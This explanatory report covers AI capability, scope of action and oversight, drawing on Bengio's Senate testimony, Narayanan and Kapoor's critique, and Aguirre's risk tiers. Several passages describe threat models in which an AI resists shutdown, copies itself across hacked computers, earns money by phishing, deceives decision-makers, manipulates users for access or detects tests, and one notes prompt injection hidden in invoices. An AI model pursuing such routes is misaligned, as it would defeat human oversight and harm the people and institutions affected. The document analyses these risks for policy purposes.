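# Raw Intellectual Power and Scope of Action: How Two Properties of AI Systems Affect Oversight

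## Background: capability, scope of action and oversight

Raw intellectual power and scope of action are two properties of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that affect how much harm it could do and how hard that harm would be to prevent. The terms come from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, who told the US Senate in 2023 that major harm from AI depends on four conditions, including these two. Raw intellectual power is how well a system understands the world and devises plans. Scope of action is what a system can affect, directly or through people, given society's ability to prevent or limit the harm. For example, a brilliant system whose only output is text for one careful reader has great intellectual power but a small scope of action, while a crude trading program with authority over a large fund has little intellectual power but a large scope of action.

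Both properties affect oversight, in which people, or systems acting for them, observe and judge what an AI system does and can correct or stop it.

### From model to agent

Current AI systems start with a model, a large network of numerical weights that a developer adjusts by training it on huge amounts of text, images or other data. On its own, a model only turns inputs into outputs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other applications.

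Additional software, called scaffolding, turns a model into an AI agent, which plans and takes a series of actions toward a goal using tools. The scaffolding sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use one of them, such as to run a program or open a web page. The scaffolding carries out the request and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or someone ends it. Memory, often files that the model can read and write, carries information from one session to the next. Permissions determine which requests are carried out. Adding scaffolding, tools, memory or permissions doesn't require changing the model's weights.

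Suppose a small firm uses one model in three ways. As a chat assistant, it answers an employee's questions about suppliers' invoices. As a coding agent in a closed environment, meaning a computer with no outside connection, it edits files and runs tests. As a payment agent, it has internet access, an email address and a bank account, and its job is to pay the suppliers. If the model mistakes a forged invoice for a real one, the chat assistant gives bad advice, which the employee may or may not follow; the coding agent spoils some test data, which the programmers restore; and the payment agent sends the money.

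The extra connections also expose an agent to attackers, who can hide instructions in any material it reads. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, point out that agents may fail to tell such instructions from the user's own request. The forged invoice could therefore contain an instruction to pay five more.

### Capability, propensity, autonomy and affordance

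People who call a system "powerful" may have any of four things in mind.

Raw intellectual power is cognitive capability, and a capability is something a system is able to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has the capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) define a capability as a behaviour the system can perform when testers elicit its best performance and give it enough resources. On either definition, a failed test does little to prove that a system lacks a capability, since the testers may have prompted it poorly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot, in general, rule out a given harmful capability.

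Propensity is what a system tends to do in real use, under ordinary prompts and safeguards. The firm's model may be able to forge an invoice but never do so. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of propensity.

Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out steps without human approval. A firm whose AI system makes payments could have a clerk approve all of them, only the large ones, or none. The model is the same in all three cases, so autonomy depends partly on how the system is deployed. It also depends on the model, because one that loses track of its task after ten steps can do little on its own, even when no approval is required.

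An affordance is a tool, permission, connection or resource that a deployment gives a system, such as the bank account. Stix and colleagues separate affordances from permissions, so they count the account as an affordance and the authority to spend from it as a permission. They also emphasize how a system is used. A military might use one model to transliterate old documents in an archive and another to help select targets, but only the targeting model is in what they call a high-stakes deployment.

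Researchers use the word "capabilities" differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, uses it for the actions an agent can carry out by itself with its tools, such as running code or searching the internet. By that definition, the payment agent has capabilities that the chat assistant lacks, while under Stix and colleagues' definition the two have the same capabilities but different affordances. The second definition suits this report better because it separates what the model gained in training from what deployment added.

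Capability and scope of action are distinct but not independent. A more capable model can do more with the same tools, and it may also gain access to new ones. For example, an agent that can open cloud-computing accounts and manage credentials can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. Stix and colleagues expect that future systems might also manipulate poorly informed users into granting further access. A list of a system's affordances at deployment is therefore a reliable guide to its scope of action only if the system cannot acquire more.

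When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can choose the model's tools and retrain it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that assessors should judge such a model by the capabilities a well-resourced user could bring out through further training, and should treat it as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a model that stays behind its developer's safeguards.

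### Control, and the steps of oversight

What would it mean to be in control of any of this? Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that the literature on losing control of AI seldom defines control in the first place. Their own definition is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, which must not be foregone conclusions, and reliably achieve them. (Nobody controls the sunrise, however reliably it meets expectations.)

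Chin and colleagues give four requirements for control. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them. There must be a working control loop, in which sensing leads to a decision, then an intervention, then new sensing. The means of control must have "requisite variety", the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's term for enough capacity to counter whatever happens in the environment. And the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks requisite variety, but so does a powerful heater whose thermostat reads the temperature once a year. Chin and colleagues add that capacity counts only when it is exercised. By that standard, a safety team that never dares to use its shutdown procedure has less control than it appears to have on paper.

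Whether control has been lost therefore depends on which person or group is meant, and on which level of their goals. The firm can lose control of one payment while keeping control of its finances. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, courts that receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can sift have lost some control over their own work.

This notion is much wider than the usual one. Bengio and colleagues define a loss-of-control scenario as one in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Stix and colleagues grade cases by severity and persistence, from "deviation", which is harmful but fairly easy to contain, through "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, to a "strict" form that ends in human extinction. Under the wider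 definition, even a broken thermostat counts as lost control, so the phrase no longer implies an emergency. The control loop is the most useful part of the account for the narrower question of whether people can still reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

Oversight of an AI system follows the same loop, but it helps to split the decision into understanding and judging. Overseers observe what the system does, understand it, judge whether it is acceptable, and, if it is not, intervene in time.

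High capability mainly makes it harder for overseers to understand and judge what a system does. The coding agent's log records every command it issues, and the programmers can halt it at any time. But if the code is too advanced for the reviewer to understand, the reviewer cannot tell an ingenious shortcut from a hidden flaw, and the log and the halt command are of little help. Chin and colleagues describe a person overseeing an assembly process too complex to follow, who freezes and does nothing, so the oversight predictably fails.

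A wide scope of action mainly makes it harder for people to observe everything an AI system does and to intervene before it causes harm. For example, a payment agent's individual acts may be simple enough that any clerk could judge any one of its emails or transfers. But no clerk reads them all, and the monthly statement arrives after the money has been sent.

Intervening in an AI system can take more than pressing an off switch. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) treats intervention as an institutional practice with four parts: what people can interrupt, who may do so, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. An escalator is relatively easy to stop because the hazard is visible and anyone may press the marked button. Even so, in February 2026 riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it.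 Many parties share control of AI agents, and a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. If the firm cancels the payment agent's bank access, a program that the agent started on a rented server keeps running.

Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly eighty percent of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing means were mostly technical for agentic systems and mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms. Two language models classified the incidents under a protocol set in advance, so the proportions are best read as rough. Still, they suggest that new legal powers alone would not solve the problem of stopping agents.

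Each strain on oversight matches a particular step only approximately. Capability can also make observation less informative, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. Perez warns that a sufficiently capable system might also get around an attempt to interrupt it. Scope of action can make judgement harder too, since no overseer knows all the rules that apply to an agent active in thirty countries.

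Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, compress the relationship into a "capability-control gap",

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI(t) stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap widens. They are careful about how little this establishes. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. They also hold that fairly limited systems can be hard to control when people deploy them at scale or connect them to consequential decisions, so scope of action can create an oversight problem without exceptional intellect.

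### Society's defences

Society's defences, the second line behind the developer's own oversight, are everything outside the AI system and its developer that prevents, limits or repairs harm. In the case of the forged invoice, a check against a register of companies might prevent the payment, the bank's fraud team might freeze part of the money, and an insurer might cover the rest. Other defences include software patches, the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, police, and the teams that respond to cyberattacks. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and stopped an intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing where it came from. Perez cites this as a case in which a private firm's own defences stopped the intrusion.

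These defences belong in the definition of scope of action because they affect what an agent can do with a given affordance. With the same internet connection, an agent can do more damage to a hospital with unpatched computers than to one with current software. Patching the computers therefore reduces the agent's scope of action without changing the agent.

Simons and colleagues distinguish lowering the likelihood of harm from strengthening society's ability to absorb it. They use three measures. Vulnerability is the background conditions that leave a society exposed, coping capacity is the resources to respond and recover straight after a shock, and adaptive capacity is the longer-term steps that make harm rarer or milder. Wide deployment raises vulnerability because when companies build a technology into critical infrastructure, its failure affects society as a whole. A decision to widen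 a system's scope of action can therefore also weaken society's defences against that system.

It is uncertain how reliable the second line of defense is. Layered safeguards are meant to back each other up, so they must not fail together, but Sienicki and Sienicki observe that prevention and recovery may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence that measures to build resilience work, partly because many are new and nobody has evaluated them systematically. They also note that AI capabilities that help defenders in cybersecurity and biosecurity may help attackers too.

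### Training computation as a stand-in

A law that applies to "highly capable" models needs a way to identify them, but intellectual power has no natural unit. Legislators have mostly measured a model's size instead, by counting the floating-point operations (FLOPs) used to train it. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication.

Training compute is a reasonable measure of capability. Bengio and colleagues write that advances in capability over the past decade came largely from bigger training runs. Computing power is also easier to govern than most ingredients of AI, because outsiders can detect it, measure it and deny access to it. Developers can estimate how much a training run will use before it begins, when there is no model to test. According to *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the European Union uses training compute as a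 first approximation. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and its drafters expected to adjust this threshold and supplement it with benchmarks.

Training compute has become a worse proxy for capability. More of the recent improvement has come from refinement after the initial training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, which training compute does not count. Developers can also train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger one, passing on much of the larger model's ability using little compute.

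Training compute has always been a poor proxy for scope of action because, as Simons and colleagues point out, the scaffolding that turns a model into an agent requires no large training run. The firm's chat assistant, coding agent and payment agent all have the same training compute.

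## Yoshua Bengio's 2023 testimony on four conditions for major harm

On 25 July 2023, Bengio testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he wrote that he used to expect human-level AI in a few decades to a century, but now thought it could take a few years to a couple of decades. He worried most about the short end of that range because he doubted that scientists and regulators could prepare within five years.

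Bengio was concerned about three kinds of major harm. A malicious person could use an AI system as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen. A system could cause harm nobody intended, as when a military operator trusts a subtly flawed recommendation during a nuclear alert. People could also lose control of a system that resists shutdown because it could not finish its task once switched off, even though nobody asked it to protect itself. Bengio grouped the conditions for such harm under four headings, which he called "choke points" because public policy can act on each one.

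### The four conditions

Access concerns who can use or modify a powerful AI system and which procedures they must follow. Bengio compares it to aviation, where very few people may fly a passenger jet, and only after showing that they are skilled and trustworthy.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its operators and society want. The testimony compares this to contracts, which cannot cover every circumstance, so a contractor can follow the letter of one and still defeat its purpose.

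In Bengio's account, raw intellectual power is the ability to understand the world and devise plans. It has three sources: the sophistication of the algorithms, which researchers or the AI itself may invent; the amount of computing power; and the diversity of the data the system uses to learn about or sense the world. The understanding can be partial, because it matters only for the aspects of the world where the system's actions could become dangerous. His example of sensing is a web search. A deployer who switches on web access can raise both intellectual power and scope of action, because the access improves what the system knows and connects it to the outside.

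Scope of action (Bengio writes "scope of actions") covers the harm a system could do despite society's defences, either directly, for example through the internet, or indirectly through people. He contrasts an AI system that controls powerful weapons with one that only controls a building's heating and air conditioning. The first can do much more damage, even if both systems run on the same model.

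The contrast depends on the word "only". A heating controller has a small scope of action as long as it cannot reach anything besides the heating, but a very capable system might find a way to reach other things.

### Which recommendations act on which condition

Bengio ended with twelve specific policy ideas, in addition to three broad calls for regulation, safety research and countermeasures. He did not sort them by condition, so the grouping below is an interpretation, and several measures could belong in more than one row.

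| Condition | Bengio's recommendations |
|---|---|
| Access | Licences for companies and people who work with highly capable systems; limits on who can obtain the source code and trained models above a certain level of competence |
| Misalignment | Documentation and safety analysis before training, before deployment and afterwards; bans or strict rules on methods that risk giving a system goals of its own, such as reinforcement learning, until there is clear evidence of safety; much more safety research |
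| Raw intellectual power | Ethics boards for research that could rapidly advance capabilities; registration of systems above a specified amount of training compute; records of the size and breadth of datasets; criminal prohibitions on developing systems with dangerous capabilities |
| Scope of action | Limits on how highly capable systems can act, for example via the internet or specialised tools; labels on AI-generated content; identity checks for social media and email accounts; restrictions on biotechnology companies' sensitive data and new organisms; research on countermeasures against rogue AI |

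The remaining idea is semi-automated screening of requests to powerful systems. It would affect both access and scope, because it would look for would-be terrorists as well as for requests that increase the AI's own power.

*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a record of the hearing, includes two of Bengio's answers that make these measures more concrete. Bengio warned that anyone can cheaply adapt a published model for a new purpose, such as trolling, even though the original training costs roughly a hundred million dollars. His immediate fix was to stop companies from releasing more large pre-trained models, which very few companies could produce at the time. He also wanted social media companies to restrict accounts to people who had identified themselves, ideally in person. That rule would apply to the public rather than to AI developers, and would reduce the scope of action of every AI system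 that tries to run fake accounts, including systems that no regulator knows about.

Most of the measures on intellectual power, such as registration and records of training data, let a government see what developers are building without limiting how capable a model can be. Only the criminal prohibitions would clearly limit capability. The measures on scope of action, by contrast, mostly impose direct restrictions. Bengio's list therefore puts considerable weight on scope, which is easy to miss because the testimony devotes so many pages to superhuman intelligence.

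### Why weakening one condition should help

Bengio writes that major harm requires certain conditions, and leaves the rest of the logic implicit. It can be reconstructed like this:

1. An AI system causes major harm only if careless or malicious people have access to it, its behaviour conflicts with society's values, it is competent enough to devise an effective plan, and it can carry out the plan despite society's defences.
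2. If any one of these conditions is missing, the harm does not happen.
3. Public policy can make each condition less likely.
4. So public policy can reduce the risk by weakening any one condition, as long as the others do not grow stronger in response.

The first step depends on Bengio's definition of alignment as agreement with "our values and norms" as well as with the operator's intentions. Under this definition, a system that helps a terrorist obtain a pathogen is misaligned even though it does what its user wants. The access condition also has to cover careless people as well as malicious ones, because otherwise the second and third kinds of harm would not require access.

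Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose that, for some future system, there is a 50% chance that careless or malicious people have access, a 40% chance that it is misaligned, a 50% chance that it is capable enough to cause major harm, and a 20% chance that its scope of action is wide enough. If the four conditions are independent, meaning that the presence of one does not change the probability of another, the probability of harm is their product:

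0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2%.

Halving the last number, for example by denying the system internet access, halves the risk to 1%. Halving any other number has the same effect, so a government that assumed the four conditions were independent could pick whichever is easiest to weaken. Halving all four would cut the risk by a factor of sixteen, to about 0.13%, so four policies that are each only moderately effective can greatly reduce the risk when combined.

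### How a capable system could widen its own scope

The conditions are probably not independent, as an example in Bengio's testimony suggests. He imagines a computer running an AI with superhuman abilities, including in programming and cybersecurity, that also has internet access and a bank account. He asks whether it could break into other computers and copy itself, so that no single shutdown could stop it. He also asks whether it could earn money through phishing or financial trading, then pay people to do what it cannot do itself. He concludes that nobody can give strong guarantees that such things are impossible.

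This is an argument about the burden of proof. Bengio's example assumes both the superhuman skill and the starting connections, and he does not show that a superhuman system would succeed at any of these schemes.

The probability of harm in the earlier calculation rises from 2% to 8% if systems can acquire scope by themselves. This assumes, again with invented numbers, that when people have not granted enough scope, a system that meets the other three conditions has a 75% chance of acquiring the rest. The chance that people grant enough scope is still 20%, so the probability that the system ends up with enough is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8.

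| Policy | Risk if scope comes only from people | Risk if the system can also acquire scope |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2% | 8% |
| Halve the chance that people grant enough scope | 1% | 7.75% |
| Halve the chance that the system acquires enough scope | no effect | 5% |
| Halve the chance that the system is capable enough | 1% | 4% |

In the right-hand column, careful permissions reduce the risk by almost nothing, because the system usually gets what it needs anyway. Better defences, such as identity checks and patched software, reduce it much more. Limiting capability still halves the risk, and in practice it might do better, since a less capable system should also be worse at acquiring scope. These figures are hypothetical, but they illustrate that the case for limiting intelligence as well as permissions depends heavily on how easily a system can convert intelligence into scope of action.

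Bengio returned to this conversion five months later in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum on AI risk. He listed more ways for a system to gain influence: earning people's trust, deceiving decision-makers, forming coalitions with people and other AI systems, and planting security flaws in communication networks or supply chains. He also described a slower route that requires no deception. As AI systems become faster and cheaper than employees, organisations may hand them more decisions to keep up with competitors who do the same, and check fewer of those decisions because checking is expensive. In that case, people voluntarily widen the system's scope because it is capable.

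### The objection that power is what matters

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the focus on intelligence. They argue that intelligence is poorly defined and that nobody can measure it on a single scale, especially across species. In their view, AI's effects depend on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but knowledge, tools and technology enable them to alter the planet's climate.

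Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of power is close to Bengio's scope of action. They describe the worry about AI in two steps. Growing capability may give AI systems more and more power, and growing power may lead to a loss of control. People who expect superintelligence, they write, are pessimistic about preventing the first step, so they concentrate on the second and try to make arbitrarily powerful systems behave well. Narayanan and Kapoor instead focus on the first step. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but want to stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

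Narayanan and Kapoor think the means to do this mostly exist. Under the security principle of "least privilege", an AI system gets only the access its task requires. A circuit breaker stops operations automatically when some measure crosses a safety threshold. Designers can make actions reversible, and simpler, more reliable AI systems can monitor more capable ones. They are less keen on having a person approve every action, since that person either approves everything without scrutiny or loses out to a competitor with fewer checks. In the example from the background section, they would cap the payment agent's transfers and delay the large ones, rather than ask a clerk to approve four hundred transfers a day.

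They would dispute the invented 75% chance that a capable system acquires the scope it lacks. If that chance were only 5%, the risk would be 2.4%, and halving the chance that people grant too much scope would lower it to 1.45%. Limits on permissions would then work nearly as well as they do under full independence, and a government would have much less reason to restrict intelligence.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in September 2025, explains the low chance by arguing that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, in institutions, laws and other people's choices, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. Kapoor similarly argued in a Carnegie Endowment podcast interview that even capable systems need human and institutional choices to wield power in the real world. He and Narayanan also deny that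 AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI themselves. If they are right, a rogue system would face defenders with tools about as good as its own.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also make a practical argument against limiting capability. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* compares such limits with nuclear weapons controls, which have been enormously costly but at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, since the core techniques are public and, by their estimate, models with published weights are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep a dangerous capability scarce, a government would need to restrict published weights and perhaps the movement of researchers, and a single breakthrough in cheap training could undo these restrictions.

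Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen society's defences. Programs that find software flaws automatically have outperformed unaided experts for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them too, and had an advantage because they have deeper access to their own systems. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which help whether or not the attacker used AI.

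Bengio would agree with much of this, since his list includes countermeasures, identity checks and limits on how AI systems can act. The disagreement is about whether those measures are enough by themselves as AI systems become more capable.

### The reply that capability produces power

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) offers a starting point for the reply, arguing that something about human minds seems centrally important because humans built Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider and no other species has come close. It adds that these cognitive abilities give humans power in the context of the culture and technology they inherit, which is nearly what Narayanan and Kapoor argue. Both sides can explain the same history, since technology separates modern people from their ancestors and cognition explains why humans have such technology and chimpanzees do not.

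For AI, the question is therefore how much of humanity's accumulated technology a sufficiently clever system could use. A model that has learned from much of the internet starts with a great deal of human knowledge, so it does not need to reinvent that technology. Anyone who connects it to the internet also gives it access to markets, software and people for hire, which is why Bengio's thought experiment involves a bank account rather than a robot body.

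An AI system might also be able to weaken the external limits on it. Least privilege relies on software that enforces permissions, and a system with superhuman cybersecurity skills might find flaws in that software. Human choices are a barrier only as long as people choose well, and a persuasive system could influence what they choose. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, therefore disputes the claim that control without alignment is sufficient. This claim is one of six theses that the group argues against in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

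Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to be bad for business, which is their answer to the slow route, in which organisations hand over control to stay competitive. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the industry, while Cruise took more risks and fell behind after it lost its licence. The example is encouraging but rather favourable to their case, because a car crash is visible and regulators could revoke a licence. If an office agent slowly accumulates access to a company's accounts, people may see no reason to intervene until much later.

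The essay also excludes military AI, because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. That is a reasonable limit for an essay, but it leaves out Bengio's own example of a very wide scope of action, an AI system that controls powerful weapons.

### What evidence would separate the two views

The most direct test would give models of different ability the same task, tools and permissions, under the security a competent firm would actually run. Researchers could then count the credentials each model obtains, the money it earns, the people it recruits and the copies of itself it makes. If the totals stay low as models improve, external limits are working and the case for capping intelligence is weak. If they rise steeply with ability, Bengio's worry is well founded. If the test used weaker security, a breakout might show only that the security was poor, and this ambiguity affects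 how to interpret the 2026 incidents in which AI agents reached outside systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor also made two falsifiable predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Persuasion matters more here because it would let a system that has no other way to affect the world act through its readers. The self-interest condition limits what counts as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some tests only asked people whether they believed a claim, and others asked them to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. An AI system that beat professional fundraisers would be impressively persuasive, but that alone would not refute their prediction. A system that reliably talked bank staff into breaking the rules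 that protect their jobs would come much closer to refuting it.

How defenders fare after a new capability spreads is also evidence. If hospitals and small businesses can patch their software about as fast as attackers find the flaws, it makes sense to invest in defences and let capability grow. If damage keeps rising even at organisations that do everything right, limiting capability looks better, though only if the limit lasts long enough to be useful. A delay of a few months could help defenders a lot, but almost only if they use it to fix known flaws.

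Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, to lead to superintelligence, because it would leave the external bottlenecks in place. In September 2025, they judged the field to be nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. But in a footnote to their *Guide*, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

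### How each side has restated its view

Bengio published the four factors on his blog on the day of the hearing. *My testimony in front of the U.S. Senate* keeps the definitions nearly unchanged.

Bengio organised his December 2023 statement for the Senate forum around two challenges instead of listing the four factors. The first is that nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably follow its developers' intent. The second is that even an obedient AI would be dangerous in the hands of people who seek domination. He still describes raw intellectual power, as something that people can direct toward "any goal, good or bad". He describes scope of action mainly as something that an AI system might seize or that organisations might hand to it.

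Bengio's policy recommendations also called for early checks that depend on a system's capability. He wanted developers of potentially catastrophic systems to demonstrate safety before full training, as drug companies must before selling a drug. He recommended using training compute as a proxy for danger, with a threshold that would change as the technology became more efficient. He also asked for a one-way off-switch that a regulator could trigger. Bengio has since proposed Scientist AI, a system that would understand a great deal but not act on goals of its own.

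Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their thesis but conceded more about the risks. Their 2025 *Guide* mostly corrects misreadings. In it, they explain that by "normal" they never meant harmless or predictable, and they regret not saying more clearly that resilience also helps with diffuse social harms. The 2026 essay goes further. It responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is a normal technology. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson accepts their account of slow effects on jobs but thinks that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary regulation.

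In reply, they acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait while companies slowly adopt new technology, so their reasons for expecting gradual economic change do not apply to misuse. They also accept that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They write that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders more time if governments do it well. These concessions bring them closer to Bengio on access, but they still oppose lasting limits on capability.

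Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative depends on legislators funding defences for organisations that cannot afford their own, and on agencies sharing warnings quickly. They admit that the US federal government is not known for being good at this, and the 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence that resilience measures work. If governments don't invest in resilience, Kapoor and Narayanan expect them to be forced into restrictions on AI that are more burdensome and less effective.

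## Rating systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence

Bengio did not explain how a regulator could tell whether a particular system has too much intellectual power or too wide a scope of action. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a rating scheme that partly fills this gap. He rates AI systems on autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that combines high levels of all three, and he wants governments to stop anyone from building it.

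Aguirre prefers this definition to the usual one, "human-level AI". People differ so much in ability that no single human level exists. Cognitive ability also has many dimensions, so an AI system that matches people on some will be far ahead or behind on others.

The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, which more than a hundred scientists and officials helped to write, adopts Aguirre's scheme. It concludes that systems with all three properties are harder to align or control than systems with only one or two. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but has little generality or intelligence. AlphaFold is superb at predicting the shapes of proteins but does nothing else. On this view, even a self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would pose a negligible risk of loss of control, because it could only drive.

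To escape oversight, a system would have to recognise that people are supervising it, find a way around them and carry out the plan. The car lacks the generality to write a deceptive email or rent a server. A brilliant adviser with no autonomy might devise a plan, but a person would have to carry it out. An autonomous, general but unintelligent agent would probably fail in a way that someone noticed.

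This is a claim about control, and a system can do a lot of damage while under control. The self-driving car could still kill pedestrians. Sienicki and Sienicki, who treat capability, autonomy and access as separate conditions, point out that people can cause severe harm by misusing systems with very little autonomy. A chat model that helped a terrorist design a pathogen would need generality and intelligence but little autonomy, because the terrorist would direct it and act on its answers.

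### Aguirre's tests and risk tiers

Aguirre gives a test for each property in an appendix. Autonomy is strong if a system can perform many-step tasks, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight. The same is true if someone could easily modify the system to do this. Generality is strong if the system handles a wide range of tasks, including some that its developers did not train it for, and can learn new ones. Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

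The table below applies these tests to several systems. Most of the ratings come from Aguirre or the Singapore Consensus. The rating of MuZero's autonomy and all the ratings of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model since September 2026, are interpretations.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic lawn mower | Strong | Weak | Weak | RT-1 |
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong | RT-1 |
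| GPT-4 as a chat assistant | Weak | Strong | Weak | RT-1 |
| MuZero, a program that teaches itself games | Weak | Strong | Strong | RT-2 |
| Future self-driving car, better than any human driver | Strong | Weak | Strong | RT-2 |
| GPT-6 Astra as a coding agent with internet access | Strong | Strong | Strong | RT-3 |

Astra's ratings for generality and intelligence are fairly safe, because Aguirre already considered GPT-4 strongly general and OpenAI's o3 strongly intelligent, and Astra is more capable than both. Its autonomy depends more on how it is deployed, but the test includes anything a user could easily arrange.

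The tiers determine what a developer must do. A "safety case" in the next table is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; may include a safety case that national authorities approve |
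| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | An approved safety case that the risk of major harm is below a set level, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus controllability, a permanent killswitch, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
| RT-4 | Over 10^27 FLOP for training or 10^20 FLOP per second for running | Prohibited | Prohibited |

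The RT-4 prohibition would last until an international agreement lifted the limits. Aguirre presents these numbers as an example of how a government could implement a cap.

The scheme sets a much higher threshold for "full" AGI than for RT-3. Aguirre reserves full AGI for systems that perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and he lists no current examples. A good coding agent can be RT-3 without meeting that standard. Because the RT-3 tests rate every property as either strong or weak, they also cannot distinguish that agent from a superintelligence; only the compute limits in RT-4 separate the two.

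Under Aguirre's proposed liability rules, the developer of a highly autonomous, general and capable system would by default face strict liability, which means paying for any harm the system causes even if nobody proves fault. The developer could avoid this by showing that the system lacks any one of these properties because it is weak (below expert level at its intended tasks), narrow (limited to a fixed set of tasks) or passive (barely able to act without direct human involvement, even after modest modification). The developer could also avoid strict liability by using at most a tenth of the compute the caps allow, or by guaranteeing that the system is safe and controllable. Companies would therefore have a financial reason to leave out whichever property their product needs least.

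### What the compute limits would allow

The training limit of 10^27 FLOP is between ten and a hundred times what Aguirre estimated for leading models in early 2025. Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed the final output, but not failed models that were discarded. If a developer trains a small student model on a larger model's outputs, the student's total therefore includes the larger model's training, which closes the loophole described in the background section.

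The running limit is harder to interpret. Aguirre estimates that a model needs roughly 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to process text as fast as a person. A limit of 10^20 would therefore allow between 10,000 and 100,000 copies of such a model to work together. (Copies that exchange messages would count towards one total, because each can change the others' outputs.)

But models that reason at length before answering use far more computation. Aguirre estimates that o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in a reasoning test called ARC-AGI, and that a competent person solves one in 10 to 100 seconds. To keep up with the person, o3 would need about

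10^21 FLOP ÷ 10 seconds = 10^20 FLOP per second,

which is the whole allowance. So the same limit permits either a small city of quick text processors or a single o3 solving puzzles at human speed.

Any fixed limit on computation also becomes looser as developers find more efficient methods. Aguirre's figures suggest that the computation needed to run a model of GPT-4's quality fell about tenfold within a couple of years. He would let an international agency lower the limits to compensate, so the agency would need another way to measure capability.

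### Levels of AGI

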